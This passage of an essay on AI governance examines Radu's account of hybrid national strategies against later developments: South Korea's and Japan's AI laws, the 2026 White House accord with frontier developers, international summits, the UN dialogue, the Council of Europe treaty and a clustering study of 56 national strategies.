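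The science ministry still speaks of "minimum regulation" and is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm. A company that fails to label generative AI could eventually be fined up to 30 million won ($20,400), according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The fine is enforceable, and so a hard tool, but a weak deterrent for a large technology company. The lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *Our Company Must Draw an "AI Map"* that amendments in force since July 2026 also promote the use of AI in the public sector.

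The Korean law also shows that writing rules down does not settle who is responsible. Lee explains that a shop that connects another firm's language model to its customer chatbot counts as an AI business operator, while a company whose staff only use AI to summarise internal documents does not. In November 2026, however, Kim (2026), in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?*, reported a lawyer's criticism that it remained unclear who owed which duties, and that victims lacked adequate procedures for redress when an AI system caused an accident by acting on its own. Radu was writing about uncertainty between governments and companies, whereas in Korea the state now makes the rules and the uncertainty has moved to the companies that have to follow them.

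Japan's 2025 act is a law but works more like a soft tool. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate and give guidance, but it sets no penalties. Counting AI statutes would therefore overstate how far Japan has moved from its first strategy. China, by contrast, regulated one kind of service at a time. It had binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, two years before the EU adopted its act. Radu's remark that China imposed very few limits was therefore out of date within a year of the article's publication.

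Six of the twelve countries (the four EU members, South Korea and China) now have enforceable rules on AI as well as principles, codes and standards. The non-binding tools did not prevent law there, and in the EU they supplied some of its content. "Ethics washing" is therefore a poor description of the European guidelines, whatever companies hoped to gain from them. The charge that such tools delay law fits Canada better. Its government proposed an AI and data act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code for generative AI in place. Britain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also relied mainly on guidance and existing law.

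### The White House accord

In the United States, companies now regulate themselves in an area where a binding rule used to apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country will stick to self-regulation for major developers.

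The commitments concern internal controls, internal and independent audits, and oversight by company boards, and have little to do with ethical principles. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Radu's scheme contrasts rules with ethics and has no obvious place for a voluntary promise to undergo an audit.

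The accord is nevertheless a good example of hybrid governance, and a more orderly one than Radu found in the strategies, because its main tasks have owners and deadlines. Companies run the controls and pay outside auditors to check them, while a government task force tracks their progress. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to complete work on control standards and board reviews in January. The accord has no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

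When the accord was signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If it does, American companies will have written part of their own regulation. Radu described a similar process, in which industry representatives helped draft the first strategies.

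## National strategies and international governance

Radu studied national strategies partly because international efforts had achieved little. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* reviews what governments had agreed or proposed by mid-2020. OECD members had adopted AI principles that stress democratic values and human rights. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, had agreed to work with international organisations to reduce the risks of AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, had an expert committee on AI and human rights. In March 2018 the government of Quebec proposed a world AI organisation where governments would seek consensus on standards and practices.

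In Radu's view, initiatives like these gave guidance but neither reformed how states govern nor met the needs of developing countries. Self-regulation was still the main response to AI worldwide. She therefore looked to national strategies, which she thought showed more clearly what governments were willing to do.

Radu's reason for starting with strategies is sensible, but the article offers little evidence of how the national and international levels affect each other. She notes that the EU members in her sample agreed on the bloc's influence and on continuing its regional work, so some of the similarity she finds among the twelve strategies may have come from the EU. She also leaves out research partnerships between Canada, France and Britain, which would have shown what cooperation involved in practice.

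### Poorer countries and military uses

Most of the twelve governments recognised a need for international cooperation, but Radu found that they usually meant exchanges with countries more advanced in AI. They rarely mentioned developing countries. Germany's strategy was an exception, promising to build up "capacities and knowledge about AI in developing countries" as part of economic cooperation.

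Germany pledged to help poorer countries use AI, which is different from giving them a say in how others develop it. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI made a similar distinction in its first report, in July 2026. The panel traced the gap between countries to their capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Training and advice can do little about the concentration of computing power. The panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%.

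The other large omission is military uses, which only three of the twelve strategies mention. Radu still believes that the pursuit of offensive capabilities drives a significant part of AI investment everywhere, but she gives no spending figures to support this.

Governments can have military interests in AI that their national strategies don't mention. Radu notes in a footnote that UN experts met from 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Twenty-two states called for a ban, while Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States were among those opposed. South Korea took this position even though its AI strategy did not mention military interests. Governments can also put their military plans in separate documents, as the United States did. Comparing AI strategies is therefore a poor way to study military AI.

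The UN talks had not settled the matter by July 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons. Tanner and colleagues report that a month earlier, President Trump had issued a memorandum ordering an update of the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The memorandum also ends government contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

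### Radu's later answers

Radu returned to the subject in a 2024 conference paper, where she asked whether revised national strategies strengthened hybrid governance or reflected "AI nationalism". The phrase, which she took from *The Economist*, roughly means that governments treat AI as a national asset and want to build and control it at home.

Evidence of more hybrid governance would not count against AI nationalism, or vice versa, because a government that wants a national AI industry has to work closely with companies. Chatham House, a British think tank, reviewed strategies for AI sovereignty and found that economic growth was a common reason for building domestic capabilities. Japan shows how hybrid governance and AI nationalism can go together. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, describes Japan's approach as "hybrid", citing a joint venture owned equally by the Japanese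 firm SoftBank and the American firm OpenAI, but thinks Japan has kept its technological sovereignty.

In the handbook chapter *AI governance pathways*, Radu (2026) compares four countries that were among the first to revise their strategies. They are probably among the eight she listed in 2024: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. She finds that the four favour soft law and innovation, and are using their frameworks to shape "increasingly convergent pathways" to international AI governance.

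The chapter suggests that the preference for soft tools described in the 2021 article survived into the second generation of national strategies. The article treated national strategies as a substitute for weak international efforts, whereas the chapter sees them as helping to bring about an international approach.

This convergence on soft law may be narrow, and it may not have lasted to 2025. If the four countries do come from the list of eight, they are all high-income, and neither China nor the United States is among them. The chapter covers strategies released between 2020 and 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act and South Korea passed its general AI law. Three of the eight listed countries belong to the EU, so with South Korea, half the list now has binding rules on AI.

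Radu's newest study, a 2026 comparison of 25 countries, also covers poorer ones. She concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates, backed by hybrid governance. Governments mainly rely on public-private partnerships to channel investment into research and computing infrastructure. The broader sample supports the 2021 article, although the worry that almost any strategy would count as hybrid applies here too.

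Radu's most useful new finding for international governance is that most of the 25 governments defer to existing international technical standards, while a minority want to lead in setting standards. Technical standards are the specifications that engineers follow when they build and test products.

In 2021 Radu pointed out that a handful of American and Chinese technology companies had the largest presence in the industry bodies that develop standards. A government that defers to a standard may therefore be accepting choices made largely by foreign companies. This fits Graz's account of private authority better than the national advisory councils did, because no minister can simply close an international standards body.

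Deferring to international standards can be a reasonable choice. A small country with few specialists would gain little by writing its own tests for AI systems, and its companies might then have to satisfy two sets of requirements to export. How much power a government gives up depends on which standards it adopts and whether it can change them for local use.

Radu wrote a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, and the Bank's own advice resembles what she found in rich countries in 2021. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) recommends that governments begin with voluntary industry standards, based on international cooperation so that rules do not fragment, and apply existing laws if voluntary measures fall short. The advice suits states that cannot afford a new regulator. It also lets companies be the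 first to define responsible use in countries that had little part in writing the standards.

### Four clusters instead of three models

In *How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers tested whether national AI strategies are converging within blocs. They would be if, as commentators often say, countries follow an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation or a Chinese one led by the state. The test covered the latest strategies of 56 countries and used a database that Antoine and Chalmers had co-founded.

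They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not depend on keywords, so two governments could score similarly even if they used different vocabulary. They then grouped countries with similar scores, which produced four clusters. The data include all twelve countries in Radu's 2021 sample, which are spread across all four clusters.

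| Cluster, as Antoine and Chalmers label it | Countries in Radu's 2021 sample | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, South Korea | Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Bangladesh, Brazil, Denmark, Italy |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Japan, Singapore | Estonia, India, Peru |
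| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, United Arab Emirates | Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

The clusters are strong evidence against the three models, at least as descriptions of what governments write. China is in a cluster with India and Japan, neither of which is considered a follower of China, and the EU's members are spread across all four clusters.

Antoine and Chalmers's clusters are harder to reconcile with Radu's finding of convergence, but they do not contradict it. The eight governments she listed in 2024 also fall into all four clusters, with no more than three in any one, so any four of these governments would belong to at least two clusters. But Antoine and Chalmers measured which subjects governments stress in their texts, while Radu compared regulatory approaches and plans for international cooperation. Two governments can both prefer soft law even if one writes mostly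 about hospitals and the other about exports.

The mapping is also a limited test of Radu's 2021 argument. One of its two summary measures is a scale with ethics and regulation at one end and growth and innovation at the other. A strategy full of voluntary principles could therefore get the same score as one full of planned laws, hiding the difference Radu cared about. The scale also treats regulation and growth as a trade-off, whereas Djeffal and colleagues found that most active governments planned both.

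Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that a country's place depends on which document they choose. They used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere. A cluster is best read as a description of one document, and it may be a poor guide to the country's next one.

### What governments have agreed since

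International summits on AI are a harder test of convergence because governments are asked to sign the same text. The series began in Britain in 2023. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. GIGA notes that the two account for about 40% of the world's AI funding, and concludes that many states now put sovereignty and market dominance ahead of shared rules based on human rights. Even the statement affirmed that states should keep sovereign control over their AI strategies.

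GIGA's account of the summit is more convincing than its classification of countries. It lists China among those with light regulation and Japan among those that favour comprehensive rules, but by the end of 2025 their laws were nearly the opposite.

Agreement was easier a year later, when the New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with a declaration endorsed by 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). But its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) points out. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept nonbinding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. Because the declaration does not require either the United States or China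 to do anything, the American endorsement is compatible with both the convergence on soft law that Radu describes and the rivalry that GIGA describes.

Radu and thirteen co-authors address the summits' weakness in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a briefing for Oxford's Martin School (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They argue that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. They want a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. These proposals would help governments follow up on their promises but would not make the promises binding. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

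The UN invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society, to the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a later expert meeting saw the dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. The 40-member scientific panel that informs it made no policy recommendations because it believed they would politicise its evidence.

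China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are gathering partners separately. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Quebec had also proposed a world AI organisation, though not with China as its sponsor.

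Companies have also gained a formal place in international discussions. In June 2026 France invited executives from firms including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a working lunch with G7 leaders. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and other companies. Radu's idea of hybrid governance fits these arrangements well, and, as with the national councils, they raise the question of what the members are responsible for.

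Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that observers who focus on rivalry between the United States and China miss much of the cooperation taking place. He says that different forums are aligning on using AI to solve the same problems, without demanding uniform regulation. This is a fair objection to treating every nonbinding agreement as a failure. But a shared project on crop disease, for example, creates no legal duties, so his argument leaves open whether similar strategies have produced shared obligations.

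The best candidate for a shared obligation is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments adopted it in May 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, but it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The EU ratified it in May 2026, which counts towards the five ratifications but not the three from members, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 but had not ratified it by mid-2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

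The treaty is also flexible about companies. Each party must address the risks that private actors create, but it can either apply the treaty's own provisions to them or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. This flexibility leaves unsettled much of what Radu found unsettled in the national strategies, but each government has to declare its choice, so critics can hold it to that declaration.

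The clearest obligations shared among Radu's twelve countries come from the EU's AI Act, and similar strategies can hardly explain them. Antoine and Chalmers place Finland, France, Germany and Sweden in three different clusters, yet the same act applies in all four. Canada and South Korea are in the same cluster as France and Germany, but South Korea wrote its own law and Canada has no general AI act. The four EU members share rules because the EU can legislate for them, which neither the summits nor the UN dialogue can do.
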